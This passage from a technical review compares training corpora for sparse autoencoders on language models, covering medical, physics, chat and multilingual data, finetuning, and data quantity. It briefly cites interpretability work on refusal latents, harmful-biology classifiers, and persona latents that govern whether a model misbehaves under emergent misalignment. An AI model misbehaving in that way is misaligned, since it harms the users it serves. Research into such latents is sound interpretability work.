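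Gemma Scope's SAEs had far more training data, with billions of tokens against 49 million for the medical SAEs. A narrow SAE that performs better with less than a hundredth of the data is using its latents efficiently, at least for its own corpus. Sparsity does not obviously explain the advantage, since the medical SAEs did better across the whole range of L0. For Gemma-2-9B, however, the target L0 rose from 20 to about 650 as the dictionary widened, so the results do not separate the effects of sparsity and width.

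O'Neill and colleagues measured reconstruction only on medical text, where Gemma Scope is at its greatest disadvantage. That text may also have been in the training data. Training used 49 million of the collection's roughly 50 million tokens, and the interpretability evaluation also processed 49 million tokens from the collection, so nearly all the passages in that evaluation had been used in training.

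The medical corpus is also less varied than its name suggests. About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into one uniform format so that the SAE would not need to use latents to represent differences in layout. This is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the same labels and answer markers recur in every example, and an SAE trained on this corpus can learn to reconstruct those repeated tokens almost perfectly.

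Examples average about 256 tokens. Suppose that 25 of those belong to the template, that their activations vary as much as the others, and that the medical SAE explains all of that variance while Gemma Scope explains 60%. The template alone would then raise the medical SAE's score by about four points, which is some of the reported gain but not most of it. These numbers are invented, and exam style could account for more, because the wording of questions and wrong answers is also repetitive. Scoring the SAEs on hospital notes or medical journals would resolve much of the uncertainty about how far format and style explain the gain, as would training a control SAE on exam questions in law or history.

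The paper's examples of medical latents include ones for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. Its examples from Gemma Scope include latents for "often", for forms of "get" and for the articles "a" and "an". The Gemma Scope latents are less useful to a doctor, but their descriptions predicted when they fired about as well, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical examples. One of the "clinically relevant" latents, labelled "Lapse Feature", fires on prolapses of both the heart valve and the uterus, so it may be responding to spelling. The broader comparison of interpretability scores used a medical SAE with about 65,000 latents and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 32,000, so it can't separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the width.

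The analysis of reconstruction error is more persuasive. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed directions that a better dictionary could have included. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and harder to predict, which fits the claim that these SAEs had captured more of the linear structure in medical text. O'Neill and colleagues go too far in concluding that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, because the domain they tested was largely one exam format. They also say in the discussion that the medical latents allow more precise steering, but the results section contains no steering experiment.

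### Finding specialised text by retrieval

Many subjects have no ready-made corpus, so Muhamed and colleagues start from a small sample of the subject and search a general corpus for similar text. They then finetune a general SAE on the retrieved text and call the result a specialised SAE. In their physics experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve the 13.9 million tokens of web text described earlier.

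They compared several ways of searching. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the sample. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the sample's. TracIn, a further step, ranks documents higher if their effect on the SAE's weights resembles that of the sample. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and adding TracIn gave only a small further gain. Training on documents found by any of these methods beat further training on the general corpus. The results are averages over three seeds.

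Unlike O'Neill and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues also tested their SAEs on the same subject in another format, namely instructions and answers about physics. SAEs trained on text retrieved with BM25 did fairly well on physics papers but much worse on the instructions. Training repeatedly on the sample itself improved the scores on physics papers and lowered them on the instructions. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE had fitted the template of the papers. An SAE could also have fitted the format of the medical questions, and a test in that same format would not reveal it.

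The tilted loss improved the detection of rare concepts and also made latents easier to describe. Specialised training with the ordinary loss had not made them easier to describe, so a narrower corpus was not enough by itself. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, report that it was enough in medicine.

Their best-known result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies, where the task is to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training set every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender. The test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender, and the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing group. The original classifier, built on Pythia-70M, scored 24.4%.

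An existing method called SHIFT finds the latents through which a classifier uses gender and switches them off. Muhamed and colleagues ran it with their general SAEs and with specialised ones, which they had finetuned on 8 million tokens retrieved with just five biographies as the sample. They repeated this with SAEs cut to an eighth of their width:

| Accuracy on the worst group | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
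| --- | --- | --- |
| Full width | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full width, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth width | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth width, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The 12.5 points are the difference in the first row, and they don't come from the tilted loss, which this experiment did not use. The specialised SAEs improved the first step, but the difference fell to half a point after the optional second step of retraining the classifier on the original biased data, so they add little for someone who does both.

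Some of the large differences at one-eighth width probably came from retraining a truncated SAE, regardless of the text used. To shrink the general SAEs, the researchers kept the first 4,096 of 32,768 latents and did no further training. The specialised SAEs started from the same truncated versions but then trained on 8 million tokens. The full-width comparison has a milder version of this problem, because the general SAEs got no extra training on random text. Muhamed and colleagues also used labels from balanced data to choose which latents to remove, and a user might not have these in practice.

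### Three ways to get domain latents

Another forum post from 2024 compared three methods directly. Its author started with a general SAE on the middle of Gemma 2B, plus textbooks in subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The methods were:

- Finetune the general SAE on the textbooks.
- Train a new SAE, an eighth as wide, on the textbooks alone.
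- Train an equally small SAE on whatever the general SAE gets wrong, x − x̂, and add its output to the general SAE's.

The first two methods recovered slightly more of the model's performance on textbooks than the third, the residual SAE. But the residual SAE's latents fired much more rarely on web text and were less similar to the general SAE's latents. This is because the general SAE already handles verbs and punctuation, which leaves most of the residual SAE's latents free for the subject matter.

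Finetuning produced almost no new latents. The decoder directions stayed close to the old ones and the encoders hardly moved, so each latent still fired on the same passages and had the same interpretation. This seems to contradict Muhamed and colleagues, whose finetuned SAEs covered more rare physics words, but the two groups measured different things. Muhamed and colleagues looked at which words each decoder direction makes the language model more likely to produce. By that measure, a latent that came to promote a physics word would count as new coverage even if it still fired on the same passages, while the other group would not count it as new. The retrieved physics corpus was also larger than the textbook collections, so both effects could be real.

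Two people also rated how specific the latents were to their subject, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. For both mathematics and biology, they rated 100 latents from the residual SAE and 100 from the new small SAE trained on textbooks alone. The residual SAE's latents scored higher on average in both subjects. The raters also marked 22 of the 200 residual latents as particularly nice, against 7 of the 200 textbook-only latents. "Nice" was subjective, and one of the raters had designed the experiment, but the result is still some evidence because the rating was blind.

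This qualifies the case for training on narrow text alone. An SAE that sees only mathematics textbooks still has to use latents for ordinary English. The author calls the findings tentative because they come from one model and a few subjects.

### Languages, mathematics and reasoning

The cleanest recent test, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), varies the languages in the training data. It compares two sets of JumpReLU SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Gemma-2-9B. In each pair, one set was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in several languages. Both sets used the same type of document, number of tokens (2.1 billion), architecture and training settings, so they differ mainly in the mix of languages.

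To steer the model towards a language, the researchers averaged the latents over text in that language and subtracted the average over the other languages. They added the difference to the latents while the model translated or summarised. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with the multilingual SAEs produced the intended language more reliably than steering with the English-only ones, and gave better translations and summaries. On Llama-3.1-8B the gains were smaller, and the multilingual SAEs were only competitive at producing the intended language. These results are for the best layer, which favours both kinds of SAE.

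The result agrees with the refusal experiment in that an SAE works better on a task when its training text includes what the task involves. Multilingual training gave better control of the languages than English-only training, even though it spread the same number of tokens over more languages, so the result doesn't favour narrow data.

Researchers have trained many specialised SAEs for mathematics and reasoning but run few controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found the same ranking, with The Pile worst and separate conversations best. This shows that their method works on a model specialised in mathematics, but they did not compare mathematical training text with general text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used SAEs trained on 430,122 sentences of models' written reasoning, in models of up to 32 billion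 parameters. The SAEs received one averaged activation per sentence and could use only three latents for each, which suits sorting sentences by type of reasoning step. This is evidence that narrow SAEs are practical at this scale, but it does not show that they outperform general ones.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained two SAEs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it solved mathematics problems, one on text where the model reasoned at length before answering and the other on direct answers. A few latents fired very strongly when the model reasoned, while activation was more even when it answered directly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model works differently in the two modes.

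Some of that difference could come from the SAEs. The reasoning SAE was trained on 108 million tokens, with a batch size of 1,024 and four passes through the data. The other was trained on 65 million tokens, with a batch size of 128 and three passes, so it received more than three times as many updates. Each SAE also has its own dictionary, so a concept covered by one strong latent in the first could be split among several in the second. This problem affects any study that compares two kinds of text using a separate SAE for each. Training one SAE on both would let the same latents describe both.

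Subjects probably also differ in how many dictionary entries they need. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that builds a dictionary from activations without an SAE, adding entries until new text stops producing new regions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it stopped at 89 entries for chat, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. At layer 4 the numbers were much closer, at 58, 50 and 44. The entries are very coarse, and the mathematics and code came from small benchmark sets, so these counts are weak evidence about real code. They do suggest that chat is a broad domain, and that the success of chat data with refusal may not carry over to narrower text.

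### What narrow data costs

The case for narrow data is fairly strong for someone who cares about one kind of text and has a limited number of latents. In the refusal experiment, one latent from the chat SAE captured the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Reconstruction also improved on chat, medical and physics text in several models, though some of these gains reflect little more than testing an SAE on the text it was trained on.

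Of these experiments, only the refusal experiment directly measured how much training an SAE on chat data worsens its performance on general text. The model's perplexity on Pile text was about 1.3 times normal with the Pile SAE in place and about 1.85 times normal with the chat SAE. A chat SAE would therefore be a poor tool for studying how the same model processes a legal document.

A second drawback follows from the simplified model of SAE training. If every training token is medical, the concept "medical text" is always present, and the decoder's bias vector can represent it, making a separate latent redundant. The SAE could then have latents that distinguish one disease from another but might have none that distinguish a medical page from a recipe. When the SAE reconstructs the recipe, the bias would still add the medical component, causing an error unless other latents cancelled it.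 None of these experiments tested for this effect, though it would be easy to do so by running a medical SAE on general text.

Narrow data also makes over-split latents more likely, because spare latents can go to finer divisions of the same concepts or to individual training examples. The number of training tokens per latent gives a crude idea of the risk:

| SAE | Training tokens | Latents | Tokens per latent |
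| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal experiment | 400 million | 32,768 | about 12,000 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, narrowest | 49 million | 16,384 | about 3,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, reasoning text | 108 million | 65,536 | about 1,600 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 41 million | 32,768 | about 1,250 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, widest | 49 million | 1,048,576 | about 47 |

In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, reconstruction levelled off at roughly 1,200 different activations per latent. The widest medical SAE had about a twenty-fifth of that. The SAEs in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, had even fewer, with 114,688 latents and 300,000 to 420,000 training tokens, or about three per latent. They still explained more than 99% of the variance in every setting, but with so little data a latent could stand for a handful of sentences, so the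 high score doesn't show that the latents generalise.

Short training runs also make latents hard to reproduce across seeds, as Ghosh and colleagues found with general text. Latents might be easier to reproduce on a narrow corpus, which has fewer concepts to learn. The seed comparison on TinyStories doesn't settle this, because those runs were much longer. None of the specialised SAEs in this section has a published match rate across seeds, so there is no direct evidence either way.

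O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrow training reduces splitting and absorption, but they did not measure either. In theory, narrow training could make both worse. A latent for mononucleosis could stop a general infection latent from firing on mononucleosis, just as a latent for pigs can stop the mammal latent from firing on pigs. Interpretability scores could easily fail to reveal this, because their positive examples come from passages where the latent does fire. A direct check would be to collect passages about many different infections and see which ones the general latent fails to fire on.

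A very wide SAE trained on general data might avoid the choice between general and specialised corpora, because it can learn useful latents for chat without a special chat corpus. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens from the pre-training distribution. The researchers then applied it to conversations with chat-trained versions of the model and found latents for personas that affect whether the model misbehaves.

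That SAE had 64 times as many latents as the ones in the refusal experiment and 340 times as many training tokens, and pre-training text may include conversations. Its results therefore don't refute the refusal result, which concerned an SAE that ordinary researchers can afford to train. The refusal group listed wider Pile SAEs as future work. Without that comparison, we don't know how many extra latents a general SAE needs to match the results of training on a few hundred million tokens of chat.

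## Blending specialised text into general data, or finetuning on it afterwards

A researcher who wants an SAE with good latents for chat, medicine or mathematics can choose between four recipes:

- Train on general text only. Public SAEs of this kind exist for many models, so this may cost nothing, but concepts that are rare in general text may get no latent.
- Train on specialised text only. A small corpus may be enough, but the SAE still spends latents on ordinary English and tends to reconstruct other text poorly.
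- Blend the two from the start, with both corpora in every batch. This takes a full training run, and so does each further blend the researcher wants to try. The two corpora also compete for latents.
- Train on general text, then finetune on specialised text. This is cheap if a general SAE already exists, but the SAE may lose general latents during finetuning.

Blending and finetuning can produce different SAEs from the same tokens. Suppose the data consist of 980 million web tokens and 20 million chat tokens. In a blend, chat has a share of w = 0.02 throughout, so a change to the SAE that helps on chat and hurts on web text lowers the training loss only if the benefit per chat token is more than 49 times the harm per web token. If the chat comes last, w is 0 for most of the run and 1 at the end. The training loss in that final stage includes no web text, and the SAE keeps its web latents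 only because it started with them and has had little time to change. The longer the finetuning lasts, the closer the result should be to an SAE trained on chat alone.

### Comparing a blend with its parts

The obvious experiment is to train one SAE on a blend of two corpora and one on each corpus alone, with the same number of tokens, width and L0, and then test all three on both corpora and on an unseen third. No published study appears to have done this, whether for several languages, web text with code, or web text with chat.

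The SAEs for such an experiment may already exist. Judging by its folder names, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three sets of SAEs for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each trained on 800 million tokens. One set was trained only on SlimPajama (a cleaned version of RedPajama), one only on OpenR1-Math-220k (worked solutions to mathematics problems), and one on an equal mix of the two. The *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing latents, dates the release to February 2025 and lists a mathematics SAE with about 32,000 latents. The blended SAE in Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* also has about 32,000 latents.

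There seems to be no published comparison of the three sets of SAEs, and their readme is 31 bytes long. Anyone could download the SAEs and, after checking that they have similar L0, test them on web text, mathematics and something new to all three, such as legal documents. With only one run per corpus, small differences would still be somewhat uncertain.

For languages, the closest published comparison is *Multilingual Steering by Design*, which compared a blend of 21 languages in equal shares with English alone. It had no SAEs trained on other single languages, such as Polish or Korean, so English is the only component of the blend that was tested separately. The SAEs were also trained on much less text than the stated 2.1 billion tokens. The training settings, 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, come to about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language in the blend.

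The paper's raw results are more mixed than its summary. The table shows these results for layer 14 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which were among the best layers for steering. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of outputs in the intended language. The second pair gives an automatic score for how well the output kept the meaning, on a different scale for each task.

| Model and task | Language, blend | Language, English only | Meaning, blend | Meaning, English only |
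| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, translation | 54.4 | 52.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma, summaries | 48.3 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama, translation | 57.0 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama, summaries | 30.5 | 44.5 | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The blend did better than English-only data in six of the eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. English-only data did better in the other two, both on summaries at layer 13 of Llama, and one of these was the largest difference of the eight. The summaries came from only 108 articles, so some of these differences are probably noise.

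Steering is also an insensitive test of individual latents. Let v be the difference in average latents between the target language and the others, and α the strength of the steering. After adding αv to the latents and decoding the result, the researchers also added back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels, and the activation h becomes

h + α W_dec v

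The dictionary therefore affects the outcome only through one vector per language, W_dec v. An SAE could produce a good vector by combining hundreds of latents, even if none of them represents a language. This may be why SAEs trained only on English Wikipedia could steer towards 20 other languages about as well. The paper gives no reconstruction scores by language, which would have tested the blend more directly. Both sets of SAEs also had the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't guarantee the same L0.

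There is little evidence that equal shares of each language would give equally good coverage. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) studied SAE latents learned from text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific latents than other languages. The paper suggests that uniform data would even out the numbers. But if frequency explained the difference, the five languages should have had more latents, since they were far more common in the training text. Perhaps latents learned from English also fire on German and French, so they don't count as specific to any language. In that case, a low count would not mean that the SAE handles the language badly.

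Other projects used an even blend. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) mixed Japanese and English Wikipedia equally, and *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) did the same with mathematics and chat. An even split is reasonable when both halves matter equally, but a blend alone can't show what each half contributed. *C²R* varied the corpus, and its new penalty had the best or nearly the best scores for problems such as absorption on both OpenWebText and The Pile. This supports the penalty but doesn't show which corpus gives better features.

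### Anthropic's extra biology text

Anthropic's researchers wanted SAE latents specific to biological weapons, but even their SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and recreational drugs. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers generated synthetic text about biological weapons and added it to the SAE's general training mix. The latents that best predicted harmful biology prompts then became much more specific to the subject.

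This is what the simplified model predicts when extra text raises a concept's pooled frequency above the cutoff. However, the update doesn't report the number of new latents, the share of synthetic text or what happened to latents for other subjects. Anthropic asked readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The case for oversampling was mainly about computing power, since covering all of Sonnet's features might need more than companies currently have for training language models.

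The same team then tested whether the additional text made the latents more useful. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts. Oversampling biology text in the SAE's training data improved the classifiers on every test set except one, labelled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the added text, so some of the improvement may come from the SAE learning the style of synthetic prompts. The gain on real users' messages could be much smaller.

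They trained one SAE on a mix that was 90% biology data, which is close to training on specialised text alone. A concept found only in the general text would appear a tenth as often as it does in an ordinary mix. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured still applied, the SAE would need about ten times as many live latents to have the same chance of capturing it.

Bricken and colleagues also found that classifiers worked better when the language model, the SAE and the classifier were all trained on text that marked the human's and assistant's turns, or all on text that didn't.

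### DeepMind's comparison of chat recipes

Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release included SAEs for chat models, but the team trained these SAEs on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without replies from the model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that the missing replies were one reason the SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful requests. They compared two main alternatives, training new SAEs on chat data alone and finetuning the existing ones on chat data.

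The team also tried several versions of finetuning. Some runs started from the SAEs for the base model and others from those for the chat model. Some runs started from a checkpoint partway through the original training, so that the total number of steps matched that of an SAE trained from scratch. In others, they reset a share of the latents to random values, in case all the latents were already used for general concepts and none were free for chat.

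Both alternatives improved probing results over the original SAEs, but the differences between versions were too small to separate from noise. Neither resetting latents nor adding the probes' training prompts to the finetuning text significantly changed probing results. The second result is surprising, because adding those prompts should have favoured the concepts the probes needed.

Automated interpretability scores differed a little more. Without resetting latents, finetuning from the base-model SAEs gave slightly better scores than finetuning from the original chat SAEs. With resetting, the scores could fall below those of the original chat SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggest that finetuning was too short for the new latents to become as well trained as the ones they replaced. The scores gave more weight to latents that fire often on chat data, so they provide little information about latents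 for other text.

The team recommended finetuning a general SAE on a small amount of chat data. That seems a sensible default because it takes the least compute of the options that include real replies. But the comparison doesn't show that the recipes produce equally good SAEs overall. The probing results cover only one task, and the team did not report how well the SAEs reconstructed general text, where training on chat alone should do the most damage. They also say that including chat in the original mix had little advantage over finetuning, but the runs they describe in detail used chat alone or finetuning, so this is weak evidence against blending.

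### What finetuning can overwrite

Finetuning can badly damage an SAE's performance on general text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then adapted it to debates at the United Nations, using a billion tokens for each method:

| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
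| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0.693 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Finetune every latent | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Add 1,024 latents and train only those | 0.774 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Add a residual SAE with 1,024 latents | 0.774 | 0.719 | 50 |

Finetuning every latent gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates. But on general text, unexplained variance rose from 28% to nearly 50%, even though the SAE used more latents per token.

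The paper favours the residual SAE, the method used in the earlier textbook experiment, but simply adding new latents worked almost as well. Both methods left the old latents unchanged, which is probably why the SAE still reconstructed general text well. The residual method also improved results on Russian text, which the original SAE reconstructed very poorly, raising explained variance from 0.455 to 0.725 with only about five extra active latents per token.

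The paper also tested finetuning on different data mixtures and for different numbers of steps. The residual SAE balanced performance on general text and UN debates better than these finetuned SAEs did. These runs used blended data only after the general SAE had finished training, so they don't show how an SAE trained on a blend from the start would perform.

A billion tokens is an unusually large amount for finetuning. In the experiment with textbooks, finetuning on at most 10 million tokens barely changed the latents. The models and texts also differed, but the amount of training most likely explains why one SAE hardly changed and the other forgot so much. Anyone who finetunes a general SAE should therefore keep measuring its error on general text and stop if that error rises too far. Including some general text in each batch would also put that error back into the training loss.

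### Why a general SAE may need little finetuning

In 2024, researchers tested whether SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of the same model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each version using The Pile, then swapped the SAEs. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE did, though in Mistral it needed more active latents.

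The transfer failed in two cases. First, the SAEs very poorly reconstructed the other model's activations with extremely large norms. These outliers made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start of the text or at line breaks. Because the errors could affect the model's predictions for later tokens, the researchers excluded the outliers from most of their scores. Second, the SAEs for Gemma v1 2B did not transfer even without the outliers. Chat training had made unusually large changes to that model's weights.

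Finetuning solved the outlier problem in Mistral. After 5 million tokens, the base model's SAE reconstructed chat-model activations, including the outliers, about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, and it used fewer latents per token. But the finetuning text still came from The Pile. Only the model changed, so this experiment doesn't show that 5 million tokens are enough for an SAE to learn a new kind of text.

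Transfer seems to work better in the next generation of Gemma. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE for base Gemma-2-2B raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, again on web text. The two increases are similar but large, so the SAE was about equally inaccurate in both models.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the effects of new text and a new model separately. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. As in the refusal experiment, changing the text increased the error more than changing the model. Moving from web text to chat raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly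 on chat did better, with only a quarter as many training tokens.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, because neither change increased the error much. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large number of conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. That could explain why the base and chat models are so similar, but it is less clear why an SAE trained only on SlimPajama reconstructs chat so well.

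The simplest explanation for transfer is that the two models produce nearly identical activations. To see whether this was enough, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on the same text and selected tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For the selected tokens they calculated

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

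The ratio would be 1 if the SAE merely turned the chat activation into the base model's activation. It measured between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE also captured part of what had changed. The latents active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50% on these tokens. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training largely recombines concepts the base model already had, making them active in new situations. They call this feature drift.

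If they are right, a general SAE already has many of the directions needed for chat, and finetuning mainly has to adjust when the latents fire. But good reconstruction is weak evidence for this, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs also reconstructed well even though their directions stayed close to random. Different activations could also produce different sets of latents even if those latents don't match the concepts the model recombined.

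To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues selected 64 latents from a general SAE for Gemma-2-2B according to how much more they fired on harmful than on harmless requests in the chat model. Together, these latents approximated the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51. When they selected latents using the base model's activations instead, the similarity was 0.34, and only five of the 64 latents were the same. Intervening with the first approximation affected whether the chat model refused, while the second had much less effect. This is good evidence that chat training changed when some existing latents fire.

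Even so, the 64 latents left about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and the best single latent had a similarity of only 0.10. In the earlier refusal experiment, a single latent from the chat SAE did at least as well as 32 from the Pile SAE. A general SAE may therefore have latents that together can influence a chat behaviour, without having one that a person would recognise as that behaviour. For this reason, finetuning on chat could be worthwhile even when the general SAE transfers well.

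### The text behind released SAEs

Each of the four recipes appears in at least one recent public collection. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes from the team that develops the Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the chat versions of Qwen3, and Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* covers a large reasoning model. The table also includes the newer Gemma Scope and two collections from OpenMOSS.

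| Collection | Language models | SAE training text | Recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | General only |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Six base models and one chat model | Qwen's own pretraining data | General only |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Chat versions of Qwen3 | FineWeb-Edu | General only |
| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning or mathematics | Specialised only |
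| Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SlimPajama, mathematics or both | General only, specialised only and a blend |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat SAEs | Chat versions of Gemma 3 | Pretraining text, then chat | Finetuning |

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind followed the advice from its own comparison. McDougall and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base models and finetuned them on conversations. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations, and the replies came from the Gemma models. They report that starting from the base-model SAEs made training converge faster and kept sparsity more stable. It also lets researchers compare a latent before and after finetuning. They describe the finetuning data as only chat, so it would be useful to know how much performance these SAEs lost on general text.

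The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs were trained on private data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was code, conversation or Chinese text. The team also removed activations with extremely large norms, many of them at the first token, so users should expect poor reconstruction at such positions. These activations also caused problems in the transfer experiments.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on chat models because these are closer to what people use, and it uses the public FineWeb-Edu corpus to make the SAEs easier to reproduce. However, FineWeb-Edu contains web pages rather than conversations with Qwen, so the SAEs may lack latents for concepts specific to answering a user. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on reconstruction may be small for Qwen models, but the SAEs could still lack latents for something like refusal.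 Finetuning them on Qwen's replies and comparing them with the originals would test this with little compute.

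## How much data is needed, and does selecting for diversity help?

A corpus that supplies 10% of a 500-million-token training mix gives the SAE 50 million activations. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose, because reconstruction stops improving long before the latents become reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction and reproducibility in October 2026, and also tested whether choosing varied activations can make up for having fewer.

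### Thinning the activations

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on FineWeb activations from one layer near the middle of each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on its own. The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents (only 65,536 for Qwen), with six sparsity settings for ReLU and two for each of the other types, giving 60 combinations. For each combination, they trained a reference SAE on 500 million activations and six more SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million, using two rules for selecting activations at each size.

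To reduce the data, they kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the new activations each time the buffer refilled. At 1%, this keeps about ten activations from each context of 1,024 tokens, spread over nearly 490,000 contexts. Stopping after 5 million tokens would have covered only about 4,900 contexts. The results therefore show that a small sample of a large corpus may be enough, but not that a small corpus is. The language model also still has to process all 500 million tokens, so sampling saves less compute than it seems to.

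### Scores level off before latents do

These are the scores for one of the Gemma SAEs, a BatchTopK with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80, trained on randomly chosen activations:

| Score (higher is better) | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
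| Probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered is nearly flat, although the unrecovered part is about 60% larger at 5 million activations than at 500 million. The other scores go up and down. The unlearning score, which measures how well suppressing certain latents removes the model's knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge, more than doubles and then falls by three quarters. Each setting seems to have only one training run, so much of this variation could be noise.

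Scores also levelled off early in other studies. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in a 500-million-token run and found that many scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens. They warn that a small gain in a score can hide a large change in quality, especially for wide dictionaries. Heap and colleagues found that 1 million tokens were clearly too few for an SAE on Pythia-1B. On two smaller Pythia models, they found that a billion tokens gave results similar to those from 100 million.

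An SAE can reach good scores without having learned much, though. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with nearly random directions preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs. Getting close to the reference after 5 million activations is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the right features.

Absorption is the one score that tends to get worse with more data. Averaged over the 12 ReLU settings on Gemma, the 500-million reference scored 0.098 lower on freedom from absorption than the 5-million SAEs and 0.030 lower than the 50-million ones. Koriagin and colleagues also saw absorption rise with the number of distinct activations in two of the three widths they tested. This fits the theory of absorption, since an SAE trained on little data may score well because it hasn't yet learned a specific latent, such as one for "short", that would absorb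 a more general feature.

The latents change much more than the scores. The next table shows the percentage of latents with a strict match in the 500-million reference, by the encoder-and-decoder test that Paulo and Belrose used to compare seeds (with a threshold of 0.7).

| Model | SAE design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
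| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
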